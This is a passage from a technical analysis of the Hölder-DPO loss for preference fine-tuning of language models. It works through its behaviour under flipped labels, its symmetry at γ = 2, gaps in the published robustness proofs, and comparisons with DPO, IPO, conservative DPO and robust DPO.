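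That could be an advantage, because under Hölder-DPO a flipped pair at margin −m has e^((2−γ)m) times the weight of a correct pair at margin m, compared with e^m under DPO and the complete loss. At γ = 2 the two pairs have equal weight. The drawback is that the fitted probabilities no longer settle at the label frequencies. Fujisawa and colleagues report that their loss remains robust in experiments despite the approximation, but they don't compare it with the complete loss, so we can't tell from their results whether omitting the term helps or hurts. Their experiments test ℓ, which is a different loss from the density power loss in the derivation.

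### The limit at γ = 0

Because of the missing term, Hölder-DPO does not become DPO as γ goes to zero, even though the density power divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in that limit. In logistic regression, Ghosh and Basu's estimating equation does simplify to the ordinary maximum likelihood equation when the exponent is zero.

At exactly γ = 0 the loss is −1 for every pair, so there is no gradient and nothing to learn from. For small γ, one can use σ^γ ≈ 1 + γ log σ. Adding 1 to the loss and dividing by γ then gives

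(ℓ + 1)/γ → −log σ + σ − 1.

The constant −1 doesn't affect training, but the σ does. With the complete loss, the same calculation adds 1 − σ, which leaves −log σ, the DPO loss. Ordinary maximum likelihood needs no correction term because the probabilities of the two labels always add up to 1. Hölder-DPO keeps only one of those probabilities, which changes with the policy.

The extra σ lowers the gradient weight from 1 − σ to (1 − σ)². At σ = 0.1, the weight falls only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.81, but at σ = 0.9 it falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A flipped pair at 0.1 therefore has 81 times the weight of its correctly labelled counterpart at 0.9, compared with 9 times under DPO. By this measure, Hölder-DPO with a very small γ is more sensitive to flipped labels than DPO.

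The ratio e^((2−γ)m) shows the same pattern for other exponents. Compared with DPO, flipped pairs have a larger relative weight when γ is below 1, the same relative weight at γ = 1, and a smaller one only when γ is above 1. At γ = 1 the loss is (1 − σ)² − 1, and the missing term is harmless because the complete loss, 2(1 − σ)² − 1, has a gradient exactly twice as large. Choosing a small γ as a cautious first step away from DPO would therefore increase the relative weight of flipped pairs, although the same choice would be sensible with the true density power divergence.

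## What does a model trained on this loss learn, and how does γ change it?

The gradient weights also determine the fitted probability at which training settles. If a share p of annotators prefer the first of two responses, DPO fits p, given enough data and a flexible enough policy. Hölder-DPO understates the preference when γ is below 1, matches it at γ = 1 and exaggerates it between 1 and 2. At the default of γ = 2, the policy learns only which response most annotators prefer, but random label flips no longer change which policy is best. Fujisawa and colleagues don't derive these results, which follow from the published loss in a few lines of algebra.

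### Fitted probabilities below γ = 2

Let σ be the fitted probability that the first response wins. A share p of the labels push σ up, each with a weight proportional to σ^γ(1 − σ)². The other labels push it down, with σ and 1 − σ swapped in that expression. The two pushes balance when

p · σ^γ(1 − σ)² = (1 − p) · (1 − σ)^γσ²,

and rearranging gives

σ/(1 − σ) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(2−γ)).

For γ below 2, the loss has only one minimum, at the σ where the upward and downward pushes balance, because the upward push is stronger than the downward push at every lower σ and weaker at every higher σ. The margin that minimizes the loss is therefore the true log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], divided by 2 − γ.

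| True share p | γ → 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

When annotators split 60 to 40, a model trained with γ = 1.8 fits a probability of 0.88 to the majority choice. Multiplying the margin by 2 − γ would undo this distortion, at least in this idealised limit. The corrected probability would still be the share of recorded labels, including any flipped ones.

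### The Savage loss at γ = 1

At γ = 1 the loss is (1 − σ)² − 1. Its expected value is (σ − p)² plus terms that don't depend on σ, so it is lowest at σ = p. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper.

Classification researchers call (1 − σ)² the Savage loss. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, derived it from the statistician Savage's work on rewards that encourage accurate forecasts. They started from η(1 − η), which is, up to a constant, the lowest expected least-squares loss for an event of probability η. They combined this with the logistic function and solved for the loss, getting 1/(1 + e^(2v))², which equals (1 − σ)² when v = g/2.

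The Savage loss levels off for very negative margins, unlike the standard losses they compared it with. They used it in a boosting algorithm, which builds a classifier by adding up many weak ones, and compared this algorithm with three existing boosting algorithms on ten small public datasets with varying amounts of contamination. They report that it was less sensitive to outliers than the other three and converged in fewer iterations.

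Because the loss is proper, the model fits the recorded labels, including the flipped ones. In the earlier example, where p is 0.9 and a fifth of the labels flip, the fitted probability is 0.74, the same as under DPO.

### Random flips at γ = 2

At γ = 2 the loss is −3σ² + 2σ³. Swapping the winner and loser changes the sign of the margin and replaces σ with 1 − σ. If s stands for σ(1 − σ), the squares of σ and 1 − σ add up to 1 − 2s and their cubes to 1 − 3s, so

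ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = −3(1 − 2s) + 2(1 − 3s) = −1.

The loss is therefore symmetric. Symmetry requires a pair to have the same gradient weight at g and −g, which is true for no other γ.

Now suppose each label flips with probability ε, regardless of the pair. The expected loss becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(g) − ε.

For any ε below one half, the noisy loss ranks policies in the same order as the clean loss, so the same policy minimises both, and we don't need to know ε to find it. This holds for any family of policies, however limited. It also doesn't require the tail contamination assumption, since the flips can fall on close comparisons as well as obvious ones.

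This is a case of a general theorem from *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014), which proved by the calculation above that every symmetric loss tolerates uniform noise. (Aritra Ghosh is not the Ghosh of Ghosh and Basu.) The sigmoid loss, 1 − σ, is symmetric, but none of the standard convex losses are. The theorem assumes a non-negative loss, so applying it to the Hölder-DPO loss requires adding 1 to the loss, which doesn't affect training. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) had already shown that minimising the 0–1 loss, which counts misclassifications, tolerates label noise. It found that squared error tolerates only uniform noise and that the other losses studied tolerate none.

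The complete density power loss isn't symmetric at any γ. At γ = 2 it is equivalent to squared error in σ, and flipped labels shift its minimum, as they do DPO's. The approximate loss's exact tolerance of random flips therefore comes from omitting a term of the complete loss, rather than from the robust divergence that motivated it.

DPO also ranks responses correctly under uniform flips if the policy can fit every comparison separately. The losses differ when comparisons share parameters, as they do in a language model. The policy then can't fit all the probabilities at once, and flips change which imperfect fit minimizes the DPO loss.

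The theorem concerns expected loss. For finite samples, Ghosh and colleagues argue only that the result is plausible. The factor 1 − 2ε shrinks the differences in expected loss between policies, and at ε = 0.4 they are a fifth of their clean size. If the sampling noise stays about the same, telling the policies apart equally well takes roughly 25 times as much data.

Experiments with other symmetric losses show both the benefit and this limit. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, trained a network to pick the larger of two handwritten digits from 10,000 labelled pairs. With the sigmoid loss, test accuracy was 91.2 per cent without added flips, 80.9 per cent with 30 per cent flips and 68.8 per cent with 40 per cent. With the logistic loss it was 89.8, 66.2 and 58.3 per cent. The symmetric loss was much more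 robust, but its accuracy still fell by 22 points where the theorem, with unlimited data, would predict no change. (The network went over the data a hundred times, so it may well have memorised some wrong labels.)

They also replaced DPO's logistic loss with symmetric losses, a method they call SymPO, and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 HH-RLHF pairs. A judge model compared the responses with reference responses. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40 per cent, the win rate fell from 84.5 to 79.6 per cent for DPO and from 85.8 to 82.1 per cent for the sigmoid loss. These tests didn't include Hölder-DPO, whose gradient weight at γ = 2 is proportional to the square of the sigmoid loss's weight.

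### Learning the order but not the strength

The cost of symmetry is that the fitted probabilities no longer measure how strongly people prefer one response. At γ = 2, the expected loss on a comparison is

(2p − 1)ℓ(g) − (1 − p).

Whenever p is above one half, the expected loss always falls as the margin grows, so the ideal fitted probability is 1 whether 51 or 99 per cent of annotators prefer the response.

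Nishimori and colleagues note that this applies to every symmetric loss. They argue that the order is enough, and prove that a policy whose implied rewards rank responses correctly earns a higher average true reward than the reference model. The proof doesn't establish how much higher, and it assumes that the data cover every pair of responses and that training reaches the exact minimum.

In DPO, β controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. At the minimum of the loss, the log-odds between two responses shift by log[p/(1 − p)]/β. In Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, this shift is infinite for any β, so only the shrinking gradient and stopping training keep the policy near the reference model. DPO has the same problem on comparisons where all annotators agree, but Hölder-DPO has it on every comparison that isn't an exact tie.

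In practice the margins still carry some information about preference strength, because training stops before they become infinite. The net push on a comparison is proportional to 2p − 1, so it is 49 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.51. If every comparison had its own margin and training used plain gradient descent, the gap between these two margins would approach half the natural logarithm of 49, or about 1.9, while the gap between the true log-odds is 4.6.

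### When some comparisons flip more often

Annotators make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. If the label on comparison x is flipped with probability ε(x), whichever response was preferred, the noisy loss is a weighted average of the clean losses with weights 1 − 2ε(x), plus a constant. When people mostly confuse responses of similar quality, those comparisons count for less, which seems fairly harmless. But the weights can change the best policy when comparisons share parameters.

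Ghosh and colleagues prove that flipped labels change nothing if the best possible clean loss is zero. Otherwise, the clean loss of the policy learned from noisy data is at most the best possible clean loss divided by 1 − 2ε_max, where ε_max is the highest flip rate. This bound can be weak for preference data. Suppose 10 per cent of annotators honestly disagree with the majority on every comparison and the highest flip rate is 0.4. If we add 1 to the loss so that its minimum value is zero, the best clean loss is 0.1 and the bound is 0.5, which is also the loss of an untrained policy with a fitted probability of 0.5 everywhere.

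Flip rates can also depend on which response is better. Nishimori and colleagues allow one rate for labels that favour the response in first position and another for labels that favour the response in second position. They argue that this is equivalent to a single average rate, because swapping the two responses reverses the label. The argument holds when the responses are in random order, but not when position carries information, for example if the longer response always comes second and annotators have a bias towards length. Most recorded labels can then favour the wrong response, as in the earlier example of such a bias, and a model trained with any symmetric loss, or with DPO, learns the wrong order. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their noise model with an annotator who has a bias of this kind, favouring GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's whatever their quality.

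### The false minimum above γ = 2

Above γ = 2, the balance point from the first formula becomes a maximum of the expected loss, which falls towards −p as σ goes to 1 and towards −(1 − p) as σ goes to 0. If p is above one half, −p is lower, so the right answer is still the global minimum. But training can also settle at the other end, where the policy firmly prefers the response that most annotators rejected.

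The threshold is a margin of −log[p/(1 − p)]/(γ − 2). For p = 0.8, it is −1.39 at γ = 3, −0.69 at γ = 4 and −0.23 at γ = 8. If a margin is below the threshold, training moves it further in the wrong direction, even though four out of five labels push it the other way. Random flips move the threshold closer to zero because they move p, the recorded share, closer to one half.

Every margin starts at zero, which is on the correct side of the line, so a comparison trained on its own would never reach the false minimum. Training on other comparisons would first have to move its margin across the line. This may be rare, and Fujisawa and colleagues still got good results in one experiment with γ as high as 8.

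### The start of training

The discount has no effect at first because every margin starts at zero. As under DPO, the initial direction of training therefore depends on whether correct or flipped labels are in the majority among pairs that affect the same parameters. With random flips, correct labels outnumber flipped ones by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε on average, which is 4 at ε = 0.2.

Training then amplifies whatever the policy learns first. Pairs that agree with that early pattern get positive margins, while pairs that conflict with it get negative margins and are down-weighted. Most flipped pairs should be among those down-weighted, but so will correct pairs that are exceptions to the early pattern.

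For example, suppose the longer answer is better in 80 per cent of a dataset's pairs. Length is easy to learn, so the policy may at first learn to prefer long answers. In the remaining pairs, the shorter answer is correctly labelled as better, and the margin might fall to −3. DPO now gives such a pair 1.9 times its initial weight, which helps correct the preference for length, whereas Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 gives it about 3 per cent of its initial weight.

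Such pairs can recover, because the weights of the easy pairs also fall as their margins grow. Once those weights are small, the exceptions may again make up a large share of the gradient. It is hard to tell from the loss alone how often this happens before training ends.

### Non-convexity and warm starts

The DPO loss is a convex function of the margin, meaning its slope never decreases. The Hölder-DPO loss is not convex, because it levels off at both ends. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos argue that the important property is the shape of the lowest expected loss as a function of the true probability, not the convexity of the loss. Their argument applies to one comparison at a time. For γ below 2, the expected Hölder-DPO loss on a single comparison still has only one minimum.

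When pairs share parameters, the total loss can have a local minimum that is not its lowest value. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the margins of six pairs. Five have correct labels and a margin of θ. The sixth has a flipped label and a margin of −10θ, so it is ten times as sensitive to θ. Training starts at θ = 0, where the total loss at γ = 2 is −3. Gradient descent with small steps moves θ to about −0.12, where the loss is −3.14 and the policy ranks all five correctly labeled pairs the wrong way round. The loss would approach −5 if θ became large and positive.

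DPO ends up at about −0.10 from any starting point, so it gets this case wrong too. But the Hölder-DPO loss has a good solution, which training reaches if θ starts above 0.12. Starting from a policy trained with DPO on the same data would not help here, but starting from one trained on a few trusted labels might. The usual supervised fine-tuning doesn't help, because the fine-tuned model becomes the reference and every margin is again zero. Training at γ = 1 for a while and then raising γ to 2 would keep more weight on improbable labels early on, though it wouldn't fix this example.

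*Fisher Consistent Loss Functions and Applications* notes that finding the global minimum of a non-convex loss remains hard, but proposes an algorithm that finds local minima and argues that these can also give the best classification rule. Li and Bradic, in *Boosting in the Presence of Outliers*, also design boosting algorithms around non-convex losses. Neither result carries over directly to fine-tuning a language model, which is a non-convex problem even with the DPO loss.

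### Choosing γ

Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that the best γ may vary between tasks and leave automatic tuning to future work. Their default of γ = 2 has a better justification than the one they give, since it is the only value with exact tolerance of random flips. Setting γ = 1 is better when the margins need to reflect how strong a preference is.

Intermediate values of γ can partly undo the effect of flips on the fitted probabilities. For close comparisons, random flips multiply the log-odds by about 1 − 2ε, and the loss divides them by 2 − γ, so the two effects cancel at γ = 1 + 2ε. If ε is 0.2, this gives γ = 1.4. A true share of 0.6 then appears in the labels as 0.56, and the fitted probability is 0.60. The correction is weaker for clear preferences. A true share of 0.9 appears as 0.74, and the fitted probability is 0.85. This rule requires an estimate of ε.

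It is also possible to choose γ without clean data, by training several policies and checking how often each one agrees with the labels on held-out pairs. The theorem by Ghosh and colleagues covers this measure because the 0–1 loss is symmetric. Under uniform flips,

accuracy on noisy labels = ε + (1 − 2ε) · accuracy on clean labels.

Policies with clean accuracies of 85 and 80 per cent would score 71 and 68 per cent at ε = 0.2, so their order stays the same on average. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so detecting it requires a large held-out set. With 2,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, and at ε = 0.4 the gap would be only one point.

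Held-out log-likelihood would be a poor substitute for accuracy, because it favours policies that reproduce the noisy label frequencies and penalises the large margins that γ = 2 produces. Training losses can't be compared across values of γ either, because each γ defines a different loss. Accuracy measures only how well a policy ranks existing responses, so a developer who cares about the text the policy writes would also have to test that text.

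## Is Hölder-DPO provably redescending, and what would that guarantee?

The loss in the Hölder-DPO code redescends, provided it has a finite minimum with invertible curvature. The published proof doesn't establish this, because it covers the divergence before the approximation and contains an error that affects that analysis. Even with a sound proof, the property only guarantees that a tiny share of extreme flips barely moves the solution. Protecting against 20 or 40 per cent flipped labels requires further assumptions, which many ordinary labelling mistakes violate.

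### The definition and the two results

Under Definition 2 of Fujisawa and colleagues, an objective is robust if the influence of flipped pairs goes to zero as r(x, y_lose) → ∞. Here y_lose is the recorded loser of a flipped pair, so it is actually the better response. As its reward grows, the recorded label's margin goes to minus infinity and the label's fitted probability σ goes to zero.

The textbook version of the redescending property puts all the contamination at a single point, but for Hölder-DPO the contamination is a distribution of flipped pairs. The proof takes the limit inside the average over those pairs, so the result covers only the case in which every flipped pair becomes extreme. If a tenth of the flipped pairs are near-ties, for example, their influence remains.

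Theorem 4 gives the part of the influence that depends on the flipped pairs. It is proportional to

E_flip[σ^γ(1 − σ)∇g],

where E_flip is an average over flipped pairs and ∇g is the derivative of the margin with respect to the policy's parameters. DPO has the same expression without σ^γ. Corollary 1 then concludes that Hölder-DPO redescends, because σ^γ goes to zero with σ.

The corollary assumes that the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded and Lipschitz, meaning that they can't change arbitrarily fast with the parameters. The theorem also needs the minimisers to exist, and its proof divides by a curvature matrix, which must therefore be invertible. Theorem 4 doesn't list invertibility as a condition, although Kanamori and Fujisawa do in their theorem on redescending estimators. The corollary's proof relies on the Lipschitz assumption for invertibility, but that assumption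 only limits how large the curvature can be, and the proof needs a lower limit.

### The proof and its gap

The argument is easiest to follow for the density power form. Write F for σ^γ(1 − σ)∇g, and K for the integral of σ^(1+γ)(1 − σ)∇g over all pairs. At the minimum for a dataset with a share ε of flips,

(1 − ε) · E_clean[F] + ε · E_flip[F] = K.

When ε rises slightly above zero, the parameters θ have to move to keep the two sides equal. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

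M · dθ/dε = E_flip[F] − E_clean[F],

where M is the curvature of the loss, up to a constant. The derivative dθ/dε is the influence. If the fitted probabilities of the flipped pairs now go to zero, so does E_flip[F], and −M⁻¹ · E_clean[F] is left over.

This remainder doesn't depend on the flipped pairs. Theorem 4 can omit it because the theorem covers only the influence "excluding terms independent of" the flipped pair, but Corollary 1 requires the whole influence to vanish. Lemma 2 is supposed to ensure that. The condition for a minimum on clean data is that a weighted sum of E_clean[F] and K is zero. The lemma's conclusion that both terms are zero doesn't follow from this, because two nonzero terms can cancel. For the density power form, the condition implies only that E_clean[F] equals K.

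K need not be zero. Kanamori and Fujisawa's theorem assumes that the corresponding integral is nonzero for at least some parameter values. K is also nonzero when estimating the spread of a normal distribution, the example used earlier to show how the density power estimator fails. With the centre known and γ = 1, an infinitely distant outlier has an influence of 2/3 on the estimated standard deviation, so replacing 1 per cent of the data with such outliers raises the estimate by about 0.007.

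Theorem 4 also claims too much for other members of the Hölder family, since it allows any twice-differentiable φ. Its proof treats the ratio h as if it changed only when the policy changes, but h contains an average over the data, so it also changes directly with ε. If we put this term back, keep the remainder, and assume that the model is correct, the influence of infinitely extreme contamination is proportional to

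[φ''(1) + γ(1 + γ)] · K.

This vanishes exactly when Kanamori and Fujisawa's condition on φ''(1) holds, which the density power form fails.

There is also a smaller error in Lemma 1, but the derivation above doesn't use the incorrect claim. The lemma states that φ(h) is nonzero because φ(h) ≥ −h^(1+γ), but that bound doesn't rule out zero. For example, the density power form at γ = 2 gives φ(h) = 2 − 3h, which is zero at h = 2/3.

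### The loss in the code

The approximation that replaces the integral with an average over training pairs also removes the remainder. The condition for a minimum is now that a single average is zero,

E_data[σ^γ(1 − σ)²∇g] = 0.

On clean data this average is exactly zero at the minimum, so no constant is left when we differentiate. The influence is the inverse curvature times the average of σ^γ(1 − σ)²∇g over the flipped pairs, and it goes to zero with σ for every γ > 0. The complete density power loss for yes/no labels has the same property. So the conclusion of Corollary 1 holds for the loss that Fujisawa and colleagues train with, although their proof is about a different objective.

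The bounded-gradient assumption needs changing, however. If no gradient of a log-probability exceeds C, moving the parameters a distance d from the reference model, where the policy starts, can change each log-probability by at most C·d, so no margin can exceed 2βCd in absolute value. Under the corollary's own assumption, the margins of a fixed policy therefore can't go to infinity, and the limit in Definition 2 can't be reached. Kanamori and Fujisawa's condition is better because it lets the gradient grow as long as its product with the γ-th power of the model probability goes to zero.

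A small example shows both points. Suppose a single parameter θ sets every margin. In the clean data, each comparison has a margin of θ in favour of the first response, which 80 per cent of annotators prefer. DPO and Hölder-DPO at γ = 1 both give θ = 1.39, for a fitted probability of 0.8. Now add a tiny share of flipped pairs from another kind of comparison, whose recorded labels have a margin of −kθ. As k increases, the labels become more clearly wrong and the gradient of the margin grows proportionally. The last two columns show the fall in θ per unit of contamination.

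| k | Fitted probability of the flipped label | DPO | Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 18.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 31.2 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 62.5 | 0.0004 |

At k = 1, the losses are equally sensitive. At k = 10, the flipped pairs have almost no influence under Hölder-DPO, even though their gradients are ten times as large. Under DPO, their influence keeps growing.

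### Does the minimum exist at γ = 2?

The influence function describes how a minimum of the loss moves, so it requires a minimum to exist. At the paper's default of γ = 2, one may not exist, because the ideal margins are infinite. If the policy can rank every comparison the way most annotators do and can keep increasing all the margins, the loss has no minimum at any finite θ, so there is nowhere to calculate an influence.

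A finite minimum can exist when comparisons conflict. For example, a policy with a single parameter θ might give margins of θ and −10θ to two equally common comparisons with unanimous, correct labels, so no value of θ gets both right. At γ = 2, the sum of the two losses approaches −1 as θ goes to ±∞, but is −1.39 at θ = −0.24. The curvature there is positive, so the influence function exists and redescends.

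Invertible curvature can still be a weak guarantee. Suppose the policy has a separate parameter for each comparison, so that nothing it learns from one carries over to another. For γ below 2, an opposing label then has an influence of

1/[(1 − p)(2 − γ)]

on the margin of its own comparison, where p is the share of clean labels that favour the majority's choice. This grows as p approaches 1. At γ = 1, replacing 1 per cent of the labels with opposing ones lowers the margin by 0.10 if p is 0.9 and by 0.70 if p is 0.99. The flipped label's pull does shrink as the comparison becomes clearer, but the curvature shrinks at least as fast.

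So a flipped label loses its influence only on parameters that other pairs also constrain. A language model is somewhere between these two cases, because it shares most of what it learns across prompts but can also memorise individual pairs. The theorem offers little protection against memorising a wrong label.

Fujisawa and colleagues stop training after three epochs rather than waiting for the loss to stop falling. By then, a flipped pair may have moved the parameters while it still had its full weight. An influence function evaluated at the minimum doesn't account for those earlier updates.

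### From a tiny share of flips to a large one

The result also concerns only the first step away from clean data. The appendix of the Hölder-DPO paper expands the solution as

θ(ε) = θ(0) + ε · influence + terms of order ε².

If the influence is zero, only the higher-order terms remain, and the paper concludes that contamination hardly changes the parameters. A footnote adds that this holds up to an error of order ε². That error may well be negligible at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.4, ε² is 0.16, and the theorem doesn't bound the constant that multiplies it.

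The earlier example shows how misleading the first-order result can be when the share of flipped pairs increases. The flipped pairs here have k = 5, and the clean solution gives them a probability of 0.001. For each share, the table lists where θ settles when training starts from the reference model (θ = 0) or from the clean solution (θ = 1.39). DPO settles at the same θ from either starting point.

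| Share of flips ε | DPO | γ = 1, from θ = 0 | γ = 1, from θ = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.36 |
| 0.3 | −0.31 | −0.24 | 1.23 |
| 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

At 5 per cent contamination, Hölder-DPO performs as its theory predicts, while DPO loses most of the preference. At 10 per cent, Hölder-DPO does no better than DPO when training starts from the reference model, because the flipped pairs have their full weight there and θ gets stuck near zero. A good solution still exists at 30 per cent, but training from the reference model doesn't find it. At 40 per cent, the good solution no longer exists. The influence function predicts θ = 1.31 at that level, but the actual value is −0.30, so the policy ranks the ordinary comparisons the wrong way round.

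Setting γ = 2 protects a good solution better in this example. A policy that starts with θ above about 0.4 keeps the right order even when 40 per cent of the pairs are flipped. But training from the reference model still goes in the wrong direction once flips exceed about 11 per cent. These flips are an unfavourable case, since each is five times as sensitive to θ as a clean pair, but they are also the kind that Definition 2 describes.

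Vanishing influence is therefore a much weaker guarantee than the identical parameters under severe noise that Fujisawa and colleagues call for in their abstract. It doesn't imply identical parameters even under slight noise, because real flipped pairs have finite margins. With β = 0.1, a recorded label has a fitted probability of 0.01 only if the log-probability ratios of the two responses, each measured against the reference model, differ by about 46. A flipped pair with short or similar responses may never reach a difference that large.

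### The tail contamination assumption

To say anything about large values of ε, Fujisawa and colleagues need their Assumption 1, which they call tail contamination. It requires that some parameter value θ* reproduces the clean distribution exactly, and that near θ*

E_flip[σ^γ] ≈ 0.

The correct model must assign almost zero probability to the flipped labels. This is the condition under which Fujisawa and Eguchi's γ-divergence is robust to heavy contamination.

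Kanamori and Fujisawa bound the remaining error for enlarged models, which include the scale factor ξ. If the curvature stays above some positive value in a suitable region around the solution, the error in the estimated parameters is at most of the order of the square root of E_flip[σ^γ]. The bound is 0.01 times an unknown constant when E_flip[σ^γ] is 0.0001, and 0.4 times that constant when it is 0.16.

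Their theorem requires estimating the scale factor together with the other parameters, but Hölder-DPO fixes that factor at 1 during training, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The loss in the code still avoids the density power estimate's bias under heavy contamination. When the flipped pairs contribute no gradient, the total gradient is the clean pairs' average gradient multiplied by 1 − ε, so the solution for clean data still makes it zero.

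The assumption also applies only near θ*. At the reference model, every recorded label has a fitted probability of 0.5, so at γ = 2 the average of σ^γ over the flipped pairs is 0.25, whichever labels are wrong. The assumption can protect a good solution after training has found it, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. In the table above, training fits the flipped pairs almost perfectly at θ = 1.39.

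### Which flips are in the tail?

Suppose a share p > 1/2 of annotators would prefer the first response. If an annotator prefers that response but the label is flipped, the correct model gives the recorded label probability 1 − p. At γ = 2, the pair contributes (1 − p)² to the average in Assumption 1.

A random flip can also hit the label of someone who honestly preferred the other response, and then the recorded label agrees with the majority. Averaging over both cases gives

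p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The same average over clean labels is 1 − 3p(1 − p).

| True share p | Flip of a majority label | Random flip | Clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When annotators are nearly unanimous, flipped labels contribute about 1 per cent as much as clean ones, and the assumption is reasonable. But when annotators split 60 to 40, a random flip contributes almost as much as a clean label, because a flipped label on a close comparison looks much like an honest minority opinion. The Bradley–Terry model allows for close comparisons, so the assumption restricts the data far more than the model does.

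**Random flips** fall on close and clear comparisons alike. In a dataset where half the comparisons have p = 0.99 and half have p = 0.6, flipped labels contribute 0.125 on average at γ = 2, compared with 0.625 for clean labels, so they aren't in the tail. The loss still has exact tolerance to random flips at γ = 2, which comes from symmetry and needs no assumption about tails. Fujisawa and colleagues flip labels at random in their controlled experiments, so we can't tell from good results there whether the redescending property is responsible, since symmetry alone would also help.

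**Margin-dependent flips** happen mostly on close comparisons, such as when an annotator can't see much difference between two answers. They violate the assumption most clearly, but they may do little damage.

**Targeted flips** fall on clear comparisons, for instance when someone tries to corrupt the dataset. They satisfy the assumption best, but as the example with k = 5 shows, they can also do the most harm early in training, because they strongly affect parameters that many other comparisons share.

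Mistakes can also be systematic without bad intent. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes unreliable labels to knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases, among other causes. If most annotators share a misconception about some topic, a correct model would assign their labels very low probability, as the assumption requires. But the policy learns the misconception from the majority of the labels on that topic, and then discounts the labels from the few annotators who got it right.

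Kanamori and Fujisawa prove a result for contamination whose rate varies from one input to the next, but only for location-scale models, such as a regression with normally distributed errors of constant variance. Their proof uses the fact that the integral of the model density to the power 1 + γ is the same for every input. For a yes/no label at γ = 2, that integral is 0.25 when the model gives both labels equal probability and close to 1 when it gives one label a probability near 1, so the proof doesn't carry over to preference data.

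It is also unclear what should count as contamination. In their impact statement, Fujisawa and colleagues take the majority opinion in the dataset as the target and treat minority opinions that deviate from it as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic content or following instructions, but say it could be harmful where the aim is to represent differing opinions. Their two published examples of suspected flips from HH-RLHF show how hard it is to tell noise from a differing opinion. One prompt asks how to snort cocaine and the other where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings, and in both cases both responses offer help. They regard the labels as flipped because the rejected response was slightly more informative. An annotator who cared about harm could have rejected it for that reason, and it is hard to see why a correct model would give either choice a probability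 near zero.

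## Do other preference losses lack the property?

In their abstract, Fujisawa and colleagues say they prove that no existing alignment method is redescending. Their Theorem 3 covers DPO, IPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO. The result is correct for the first four, but Dr. DPO redescends under the same conditions as the loss in the Hölder-DPO code. Several other losses from 2024 also have weights that go to zero, wholly or in part.

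### The four losses that don't redescend

IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that pulls every margin towards 1/2. Conservative DPO assumes a flip rate c and smooths the labels, treating each one as correct with probability 1 − c. Robust DPO also assumes a flip rate c, but it corrects the loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. The table omits constant factors for IPO.

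| Loss | Gradient weight | Limit as σ → 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − σ | 1 |
| IPO | 1/2 − g | ∞ |
| Conservative DPO | 1 − σ − c | 1 − c |
| Robust DPO | 1 − σ + c/(1 − 2c) | (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) |

With c = 0.2, an extreme flipped pair has a weight of 0.8 under conservative DPO and 1.33 under robust DPO. Under IPO, a pair at a margin of −5 has 11 times its initial weight, and the weight keeps growing as the margin falls.

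The published proofs for DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO only show that the limit of the influence is below some positive number, which doesn't rule out zero. A simpler argument works for all four losses. They are convex functions of the margin, so their gradient weight can only rise or stay level as the margin falls. If the weight is positive at some margin, it can't fall to zero at a lower one.

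Two of the objectives in Theorem 3 also contain misprints. The conservative DPO objective has a minus sign where label smoothing needs a plus, which makes it a constant multiple of robust DPO. The limit is 1 − c with either sign. The IPO objective applies the logistic function to the margin before squaring. As printed, that loss would redescend, because the logistic function flattens at very negative margins. The gradient in the proof omits the logistic function and gives the correct infinite limit.

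### Tolerating flips without redescending

Robust DPO can handle heavy contamination without ignoring improbable labels. If labels flip at random with probability exactly c, the expected value of its loss equals the DPO loss on clean data. In the earlier example, where 90 per cent of annotators prefer the first response and a fifth of the labels flip, DPO fits a probability of 0.74, while Robust DPO with c = 0.2 recovers 0.9. Conservative DPO fits 0.64, because its label smoothing moves the probability further toward 0.5, the same direction as the flips.

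The correction depends on knowing the flip rate. If the true rate in this example is 0.1 and the developer sets c to 0.2, the corrected preference is 1.03. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the margin grows without limit. The weight also never falls below c/(1 − 2c), even for labels the policy already fits. When each comparison has only one label, a flexible policy can therefore keep growing more confident in wrong labels.

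IPO's influence is unbounded and does not redescend, but IPO can still tolerate random flips. Its ideal margin for a comparison is p − 1/2, where p is the recorded share preferring the first response. Random flips at rate ε multiply this margin by 1 − 2ε. If the margins are linear in the parameters, the whole solution shrinks by the same factor and every comparison keeps its order. Manwani and Sastry found this tolerance to uniform noise for squared error. The guarantee is at best approximate for a language model, because its margins are not linear in its parameters.

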